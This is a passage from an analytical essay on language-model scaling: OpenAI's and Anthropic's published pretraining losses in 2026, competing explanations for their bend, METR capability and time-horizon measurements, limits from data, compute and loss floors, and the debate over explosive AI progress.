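A chart by date can't separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods without the compute figures that Raschka asked for. It also can't show the total gain in effective compute, because the loss floor is unknown. The next table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to go from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 under three invented floors. It assumes that the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.155, one of the values implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for general text. The exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different.

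| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, GPT-4.5 | Loss above the floor, GPT-6.2 Astra | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.576 | 0.461 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | 0.376 | 0.261 | 11 times |
| 0.65 | 0.226 | 0.111 | 98 times |

The two published losses are consistent with either a modest or an enormous improvement. Even if the middle row is correct, outsiders don't know whether OpenAI used 11 times the compute with old methods, the same compute with methods 11 times as efficient, or something in between.

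The calculation also gives a reason to take the break seriously. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in nats should get smaller, but OpenAI's yearly fall got larger. Steady growth in effective compute can't explain that, so something else must have changed, either in OpenAI's training or in how well the test measures it.

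An outsider with compute figures could check whether the 2026 models lie on the line through the earlier ones. If they did, bigger runs would explain the fall. If they lay below it, the cause would be better methods, better data or data more like the test, and an outsider still couldn't tell which from the chart. OpenAI could find out by training small models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data.

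### Competing explanations

People have offered at least five explanations of the 2026 break, and several could be true at once. Each predicts something that OpenAI could check or that outsiders will eventually see.

| Explanation | What would favor it |
|---|---|
| A real acceleration in pretraining | The steep fall continues through 2027 and appears on other texts and at other companies |
| Catching up after failed efforts | The fall slows once OpenAI has used its backlog of improvements |
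| More code in the training data | Loss on prose bends less than loss on code |
| A change of tokenizer | The break shrinks when OpenAI converts the losses to bits per byte |
| A small test set | The break shrinks on a second, larger sample of code |

In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) makes the case that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's lines meet at almost exactly that date. gw thinks OpenAI solved its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then scaled up several times in quick succession using computing capacity it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for a large training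 run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the leading hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

This fits the flat stretch well. It also fits an otherwise odd detail noted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.149 in 44 months, or about 0.04 a year. If the company has caught up and returns to that average, its best loss will be about 0.71 in June 2027. If it keeps up the rate of 0.156 a year, the loss will be about 0.64, well past the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. Six months should be enough to tell which is happening, if OpenAI keeps publishing.

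Training data is harder to dismiss as an explanation. OpenAI tests on code, and a model that has seen more code in training will predict code better without necessarily becoming better at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous things that large companies still tune. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by using benchmark scores instead of loss. They combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold.

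Their runs were tiny by commercial standards, and the benchmark scores were noisy. But if data accounts for even half of the recent progress at OpenAI, loss on a fixed set of code is a risky way to measure that progress. Better data and data that merely resembles the test code would both lower the loss, but only better data would help much with other work. OpenAI could largely settle which kind is responsible by publishing losses on news, fiction and scientific papers next to its losses on code.

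The tokenizer explanation mostly applies to the years before the break. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o onwards. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published figures don't correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and so a higher loss per token. If the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859 per token with the old tokenizer. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide a fall of about 0.045, or two years of progress at METR's earlier rate. Correcting for it would make the flat stretch steeper and the break smaller. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

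OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is. Random noise, at least, is an unlikely cause. Every model is tested on the same text, so a difficult passage raises all the losses together and its effect mostly cancels out in comparisons between models. If the difference between two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average difference over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.005 nats. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 nats lower than GPT-4.5's. Neighboring tokens in a file aren't independent, but the set would have to be equivalent to fewer than about 80 independent tokens for noise to plausibly explain that gap.

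A more serious danger is that a small set is unrepresentative. It might come from a few projects written in one style, and newer training data might resemble that style. Researchers who use the same small set for years may also end up choosing methods that suit it. Unlike random noise, these faults would produce a smooth curve, so the smoothness of the published curve doesn't rule them out.

### Anthropic's losses

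A second company's data can help here, because Anthropic used a different test, though only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

| Claude model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
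| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These figures come from 机器之心, which describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, though they fit a milder description. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by 0.031 a year, one and a half times as fast. Extending that second period to the unreleased November model raises the rate to 0.043 a year, about twice the rate before Mythos Preview. So a good part of the bend in Anthropic's curve depends on counting a model without a release delay, which METR chose not to do for OpenAI.

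METR added a comparison to its analysis after Anthropic published. According to Techkoll's report on the comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

This fits gw's explanation, since a company that never stalled has no backlog to apply and shows no dramatic break. OpenAI's lost time probably accounts for most of the difference between a ratio of about seven and a ratio of about two. It is also a reason to be cautious about the widespread belief in 2024 that pretraining itself had stalled. But Anthropic's curve also bends somewhat, and OpenAI's tokenizer and test set can't explain that. If this smaller bend is real, its cause is something the two companies have in common, such as faster growth in compute, more code in the training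 data or more help from AI in research. Half a year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which.

### Capability scores that do not bend

If OpenAI's base models began improving several times faster in February 2026, capability scores should have started rising faster too. METR finds no break in trend at that time in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or in its own combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). The clearest acceleration in the ECI came in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen about 90% faster since then.

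The scores on Anthropic's version of the index show the mismatch clearly. The table below gives rates calculated from the published losses and scores and the models' approximate dates. Values in the third column can be compared only within a company.

| Interval | Months | Fall in loss per year | Rise in score per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 | 0.002 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 19 | 0.089 | 17 |
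| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 | 16 | 0.022 | 22 |
| Fable 5 to the unreleased November model | 5 | 0.060 | 39 |

OpenAI's scores rose more slowly in the interval when its loss fell fast. Anthropic's scores rose faster when its loss fell faster, but they also rose by 16 points a year when its loss didn't change. These intervals are too few to establish a law, but they rule out a fixed ratio between falls in loss and gains in capability, so a sevenfold acceleration in one doesn't imply a sevenfold acceleration in the other. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan regards loss as setting a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper one.

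Three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch on December 5, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. A company can improve how well a model predicts text or how well it uses extra output tokens, the text it writes while working on a problem. The ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need, so they reflect both kinds of progress, while the base model's loss reflects only better text prediction. OpenAI may have spent 2024 and 2025 mostly improving the use of output tokens and 2026 mostly improving the base model. If the total gain was 15 points every year, for example, but the base model's contribution rose from 1 point a year in 2024 and 2025 to 10 points in 2026, the total would rise in a straight line while the loss suddenly began to fall much faster.

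机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models can complete more tasks without any written reasoning as their loss falls, which supports this explanation because a better base model should need less written reasoning. The explanation's weakness is that it requires a coincidence, in which one kind of progress slowed down by about as much as the other sped up. METR could easily test it by giving every model the same small, fixed limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026 that the usual scores don't.

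### Breaks at single companies

Another complication is that the ECI trend follows the best score at each date, whichever company holds it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) separates the companies and finds that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no similar acceleration then, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025.

Two accelerations can look like one in a chart of this kind. Suppose one company speeds up from 8 points a year to 16 and takes the lead, and a year later a rival speeds up from 9 to 18 and overtakes it. The frontier's rate of improvement doubles the first time but rises only from 16 to 18 the second time, a change too small to see in a chart of noisy scores. The overall ECI has no break in early 2026, but that is compatible with a large change at Anthropic a few months before.

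METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence when it studied that change. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. However, it states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

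nostalgebraist suggests a less novel cause. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning roughly doubled OpenAI's rate of progress in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. The size of the change is about right, and so is its shape, with a roughly straight line on either side of the break. It would leave Anthropic with a faster rate of progress but no reason to expect another doubling soon.

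dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same scores and found another possibility. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, above its previous largest family, Opus. A bigger model can give a one-time jump. If a company gains 15 points a year and also gains 8 points once from a new size of model, a line fitted through that year will rise by 23 points, though nothing has happened to the underlying rate. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit the data. But a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well, which is still an acceleration, though smaller than a doubling.

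There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the public evidence about why is poor. METR saw more than its critics did, so its view deserves some extra weight, but readers can't check how much. Losses, scores and compute for each pretraining run would help more here than another year of product releases.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as a time horizon rather than a benchmark percentage. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR then plots models' horizons against their release dates and reports how long the horizon takes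 to double.

Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for these errors, because the human times often rest on a few successful attempts or on a rough estimate. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

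If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and on a logarithmic axis the whole line moves down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it does change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for its harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons are doubling faster than METR's line implies.

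Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions an assumption behind both calculations, that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming its shape. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up as it crossed the easy stretch and slow down again afterwards. It therefore makes sense to check whether a bend in the time-horizon chart falls in that stretch before attributing it to something the laboratories did.

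A more basic difficulty is that recent models' capabilities are getting harder to measure, as METR's update for late 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title. A horizon is well determined only when the test includes plenty of tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. The 50% point then lies beyond every task in the set, and its position depends on how steeply the fitted curve falls. If the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, the horizon is 64 hours. If the odds are instead inversely proportional to length to the power 0.6, it is about 161 hours. The data near 80% can barely distinguish the two curves.

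Longer tasks would solve this, but someone has to write them, and skilled people have to spend days doing each one to time it. That is slow work when new models arrive every couple of months. An acceleration in time horizons would therefore be hardest to confirm in the models where people most want to detect it, and the lack of a break in the index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it was a few years ago.

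### The proposal to cap loss

Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan supports sharing the data but opposes using loss as the main limit. He argues that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning and that companies could make their losses look worse at almost no commercial cost. He also argues that a cap would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Lorica notes a related worry that companies would use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues also fear that unused methods would accumulate, and that a company could apply them all at once if it broke the limit or the limit ended. They still favor the proposal on balance, as one part of a wider agreement.

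## Judging how much further scaling can go

Larger training runs could stop being worthwhile for four reasons. The loss could come close to the irreducible loss, which no model can get below. Developers could run out of text. They could run out of chips, electricity or money. Or the loss could keep falling without making models more useful. People who claim that scaling has hit a wall seldom say which reason they mean, even though a developer who is short of text has options that one near the irreducible loss doesn't.

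### The distance to the floor

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the loss an ideal predictor would still have. For a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the published fits give different estimates of how much loss remains above E.

| Constants | Floor (E) | Size term | Data term | Gap above the floor |
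|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| Refit, five outlying runs included | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.12 |

All four rows describe the same set of experiments, and Besiroglu and colleagues produced the last two. The gap in the last row is half the gap in the first. The size term barely changes, so almost all of the difference comes from the data term. The fits with a larger data term have a lower floor.

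This matters a great deal for planning. Suppose a developer wants to lower Chinchilla's loss by another 0.1 nats. With the unrounded original constants that takes about 40 times the compute, and with the refit about 300 times. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03. Moving the floor down or up by that much, with the exponents unchanged, turns the 300 into about 70 or about 6,000. (This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because a fit with a higher floor would also have steeper exponents.)

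Runs with a loss far above the floor give a poor estimate of it, because a lower floor with a slower approach looks almost the same as a higher floor with a faster one. For example, take two invented curves that both start at a loss of 2.5, one with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.150, the other with a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.183.

| Compute | Loss if the floor is 1.7 | Loss if the floor is 1.8 |
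|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 10 | 2.266 | 2.259 |
| 100 | 2.101 | 2.101 |
| 10,000 | 1.901 | 1.929 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.801 | 1.856 |

A team whose runs cover the first three rows would have to tell apart two curves that differ by at most 0.007 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the published chart only to within about 0.01. Averaging over many runs would remove some of that error, but not an error that affects all the small runs in the same way. At a million times the starting compute, one curve has reached the other's floor and is still falling.

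The fitted E may not be a true floor even for the text it comes from. For example, if every run in the grid uses the same short context, E includes whatever loss a longer context would remove. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that studies differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the optimization method, and that any of these differences can change the conclusion.

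In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues made an earlier guess at the floor, based on the scale at which their compute and data laws begin to contradict each other. They conjectured that a transformer at that scale would have extracted all the reliable information in text, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. This is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69, but probably by luck, because the tokenizers and texts were different and the guess depended on the 2020 rule for splitting compute, which turned out to be wrong.

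### Why losses follow power laws

A theory of why power laws arise might predict where they stop holding. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the form of their equation with results for simpler cases. In two-layer networks, the size penalty should shrink as N^(−1/2), and standard training methods can't guarantee that the data penalty shrinks faster than D^(−1/2). Their fitted exponents were well below one half, and they suggested that future models and training methods should try to raise them. If a method succeeded, loss would approach its floor faster than any existing curve implies.

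One family of theories derives the scaling exponent from the geometry of the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats the data as points on a d-dimensional surface, where nearby points have similar answers. A model with N parameters can divide the surface into roughly N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model fits a straight-line approximation in each region, the error grows as the square of the width and a squared-error loss grows as the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions, and halving the reducible loss would take about eight times as many parameters.

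In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended this argument to training examples, which also divide the surface more finely as they accumulate. They tested it by having one network generate data of a chosen dimension d for another to learn. The exponents closely matched 4/d, though the match was less clear with ordinary image datasets. Adding noise to the images strongly changed the exponent, but merging the labels into broader categories did not. If language behaves the same way, changing the training data could alter the slope of a scaling law as well as its height.

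The same theory describes what happens when only one resource grows. If the dataset size D grows and the model doesn't, the loss approaches the best that this model can do, and the remaining difference shrinks as 1/D. Bahri and colleagues observed this pattern across several architectures and datasets. A loss curve may therefore flatten only because the other resource is short, in which case adding more of it should lower the loss again. When both resources grow, the law can hold until the loss reaches its floor, as long as the surface stays smooth at ever finer scales. That assumption is doubtful for text, where inserting the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

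In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead assume that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge and skill one by one, starting with those that are useful most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, and summing their frequencies gives a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−α). If each skill takes a certain number of examples to learn, the number of skills learned from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

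In an artificial task made up of many independent subtasks, Michaud and colleagues found that networks learned each subtask abruptly while the total loss fell smoothly. This would reconcile smooth loss curves with abilities that appear suddenly. The results for language support the theory less well. With α at 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. But the refit estimates the data exponent at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, while the theory predicts 0.26.

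If this account is right, the scaling law holds as long as there are rarer skills left to learn. It would fail sooner if there were fewer very rare skills than the power law implies. A developer could also change the order in which a model learns skills by changing its training data, since a proof technique that is rare on the web may be common in a collection of mathematics papers.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to the model rather than the text. A transformer has to represent many more features than its width has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. This interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows roughly as m³, so this part of the loss falls roughly as N^(−1/3). Regardless of the entropy of text, this power law would end when a model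 became wide enough to represent its features without overlap, or when someone found a design with less interference.

Because three very different accounts can all produce an exponent near one third, a match with the measured value is weak evidence for any of them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also lists at least three rival explanations and calls the causes of scaling laws poorly understood. The theories give good reasons to expect that a scaling law might bend, but none can yet predict how much compute it would take to reach that point.

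### The supply of text

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the stock of public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure allows for discarding poor text and using good text more than once. If datasets kept growing at the historical rate, the largest would match the stock between 2026 and 2032.

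Scaling laws can convert the stock of training text into a size of training run. Using their valley method, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a dense model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 292 trillion tokens. This takes 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 460 times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model. If training compute grew fivefold a year from that 2024 run, developers would use up the stock in 2028. Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, with its faulty constants, gave 1,426 trillion tokens for the same model, so a forecast based on it would have dated the shortage much too early.

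The largest runs don't seem to have grown that fast. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts them far from the limit if they follow the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. But Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used about 780 tokens for each of the 23 billion parameters active at a time. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 114 trillion tokens, more than a third of the stock. Mixture-of-experts designs and small models built to be cheap to run therefore bring a shortage of text closer, even though they save compute.

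A total for all text also doesn't show that developers run out of the best sources, such as encyclopedias, long before they run out of web pages. In 2022, Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times, but it covered only 13% of the available GitHub code. Much of the stock also belongs to publishers and websites that can refuse to license it.

### Getting more from the same text

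Repeating text works well for a while. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how often they repeated the data. They replaced the token count in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with an effective number,

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))],

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and the fitted constant R* is about 15.4. The benefit of each further pass decays exponentially.

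| Passes through the data | Worth, as a multiple of the unique tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same data for four passes works nearly as well as training once on four times as much data. By 40 passes, more repetition adds almost nothing, and in practice a large model may begin to memorize the text and do worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a developer short of prose could fill up to half of the training mix with code without harming the model's performance on natural-language tasks.

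The ceiling of 16.4 holds only for one way of training. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made the models worse. The team prevented this by using weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, at about 30 times its usual strength. The loss then fell steadily as model size increased. Training several models independently and averaging their predictions further lowered the limit that the loss approached.

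With 200 million tokens, the full method performed as well as the ordinary recipe would have with 5.17 times as much data. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single model an eighth of the size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. The fitted laws imply that the saving would persist with more data, but frontier runs use about 100,000 times as many tokens, so applying the laws to them is a long extrapolation. If a fivefold saving did hold for a run like Chinchilla's, its data term in the refitted formula would fall from 0.075 to 0.041, a gain of 0.03 nats.

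Like these methods, synthetic data (text that models generate for training) uses more compute to make up for a shortage of human text. In mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, synthetic data can include correct solutions that no person has written, so the amount of human text sets no clear limit on it. Programs can't check answers this way in history or law, and a model that rewrites its training text may add variety but can't add missing facts. The shortage of text is therefore likely to limit scaling more in subjects like history and law than in mathematics and coding.

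### Compute, power and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of advanced chips. Such a run would need about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3, whose training cluster drew roughly 27 megawatts. At the same efficiency and duration, it would draw 135 gigawatts, which no one could supply. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve power use, and the run to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the requirement to about 6 gigawatts. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

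These figures describe what companies could build. Going from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of nearly sevenfold a year, faster than the historical rate of about fivefold. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and may find those uses better than a larger training run. The size of the largest run can therefore stay flat for years while total compute grows quickly, and an outsider who saw only the run sizes could mistake that choice for a limit.

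Cost is one reason for the choice. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. At the same prices, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $280 billion. Better chips will lower that figure, perhaps severalfold, but it would still be a very large sum to spend on a single model.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also reduce loss surprisingly little under the 2022 scaling laws. With the best split of compute, the unrounded original formula gives a loss 0.03 nats above the floor and the refit gives 0.02, so nearly 90% of Chinchilla's gap would be gone. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the estimated stock of text. (Epoch AI considered data a looser constraint than power, partly because it also counted images, audio and video.) The formulas aren't reliable over a 340,000-fold extrapolation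 in compute, but if they are even roughly right, a developer who could pay for such a run would reach the limits on text and loss at about the same time as the limit on power.

### Lower loss without more ability

Models may still be far from the limit of what they can do even when their loss is near its floor. According to Weights & Biases' account of a discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, the team cared about small improvements in loss because a model that compresses text better has found more of the text's structure. A slight gain can therefore produce a disproportionately large change in behaviour. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds fit this idea, as does GPT-4.5's ten-point lead over GPT-4o in capability score.

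A model's loss on code could also keep falling without the model getting any better at programming. Part of the remaining loss comes from how programmers name their variables and where they break their lines, and the model could lower its loss by learning those habits. In Michaud and colleagues' account, the skills a model has yet to learn at any stage are the rarest ones. These might be obscure trivia or steps in a proof that only a few mathematicians could find.

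A developer could detect this limit by giving a series of base models the same post-training and cap on answer length, then testing them on tasks that none had mastered. If their losses kept falling while their scores stayed level, loss would have stopped being a useful target. Nobody has published such a series for frontier models. Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models released up to July 2026 found that lower loss still correlated with higher scores, so there is little sign of the limit yet.

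### The 2024 claims of a wall

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of one another that the leading laboratories were disappointed with their newest models. According to The Information, OpenAI employees found that Orion, the company's next large model, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that there was no wall.

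Sutskever explained the reasoning in a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December. He said that compute was still growing but "we have but one internet", and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end, and named AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors.

Recent history made a slowdown easy to believe. GPT-4 had topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for as long. OpenAI then released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 30 times GPT-4o's price for input text. Many commentators took its modest benchmark scores as proof that scaling had reached its limit, but by then they were comparing it with reasoning models such as o1, whose scores came largely from training done after pretraining. OpenAI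 withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that summer.

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that the reporters had noticed a real plateau. Both companies' curves were flat at the time, except for GPT-4.5, the model that drew the most criticism. GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product for its price, but it is poor evidence that larger runs had stopped lowering the loss.

The broader claim that further pretraining would bring little improvement was wrong. Don't Worry About the Vase dates OpenAI's renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. The loss fell four times as much from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra as it had from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. People who expected AI progress as a whole to stall were even more mistaken, since Epoch AI found that capability scores had already started rising faster in 2024.

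The optimists were also partly wrong. Raschka recalls arguing throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing. He was right that further gains were possible, but most of the base models OpenAI released that year had plateaued. If gw is right that the company spent two years failing to scale up, the cause was engineering rather than a fundamental limit, and Altman's denial of a wall was true of the field even though OpenAI itself was stuck.

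Sutskever's argument is harder to judge. The supply of human text is finite, and nothing published in 2026 contradicts that, but the loss curves don't show whether the newest models learned from fresh text, repeated text or text that other models wrote. If they relied heavily on synthetic data, pretraining as people knew it in 2024 may have ended, even though pretraining continued to improve.

Better data at the time would not have settled the dispute. Suppose an analyst in March 2025 had known OpenAI's losses and assumed, as many people did, that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. With an exponent of 0.155, ten times the compute should remove 30% of the loss above the floor. The actual drop, from 0.91 to 0.876, would then imply a floor of about 0.80, and the analyst could have concluded that OpenAI was close to the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra went below that floor twenty months later. The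 estimate also ignores that GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 used different tokenizers. If GPT-4.5's tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on the same code, the corrected drop is more than twice as large and the implied floor is about 0.69, which no published OpenAI model has reached.

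## Judging whether progress will become explosive

Some people expect progress to become explosive, with AI systems doing AI research and so improving themselves faster and faster. Power laws seem to count against this. With Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a million. An AI that designed its own successor would face the same returns, so each round of self-improvement should take far more resources than the last, and the process should soon slow to a halt.

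### What the power law leaves out

A scaling law doesn't include time, so it can hold exactly while progress speeds up. Suppose a company's effective compute grows tenfold in one year, a hundredfold in the next and ten-thousandfold in the third. With an exponent of 0.05, its models' loss falls by 11%, then 21%, then 37%. If effective compute somehow grew without limit in a finite time, the loss would reach its floor in that time whether the exponent was 0.05 or 0.5.

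Effective compute includes better methods as well as more chips, so an AI that finds better methods raises it without any new chips. This makes such fast growth seem less absurd than if it had to come from chip factories. Improvements do get harder to find, as the argument from diminishing returns holds, but whether progress becomes explosive depends on how much more research it takes to double efficiency again. The argument relies on the exponent of a loss curve, which is a different quantity.

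### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth curves

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated what smooth trends imply about how abruptly AI will change the world. Christiano expected trends to continue because many people compete to improve any profitable technology. He thought that a slightly worse AI, already having large effects, would come before one that transforms the economy. He also expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Either doubling would be far faster than any growth on record, so Christiano still expected fast progress, but with more warning.

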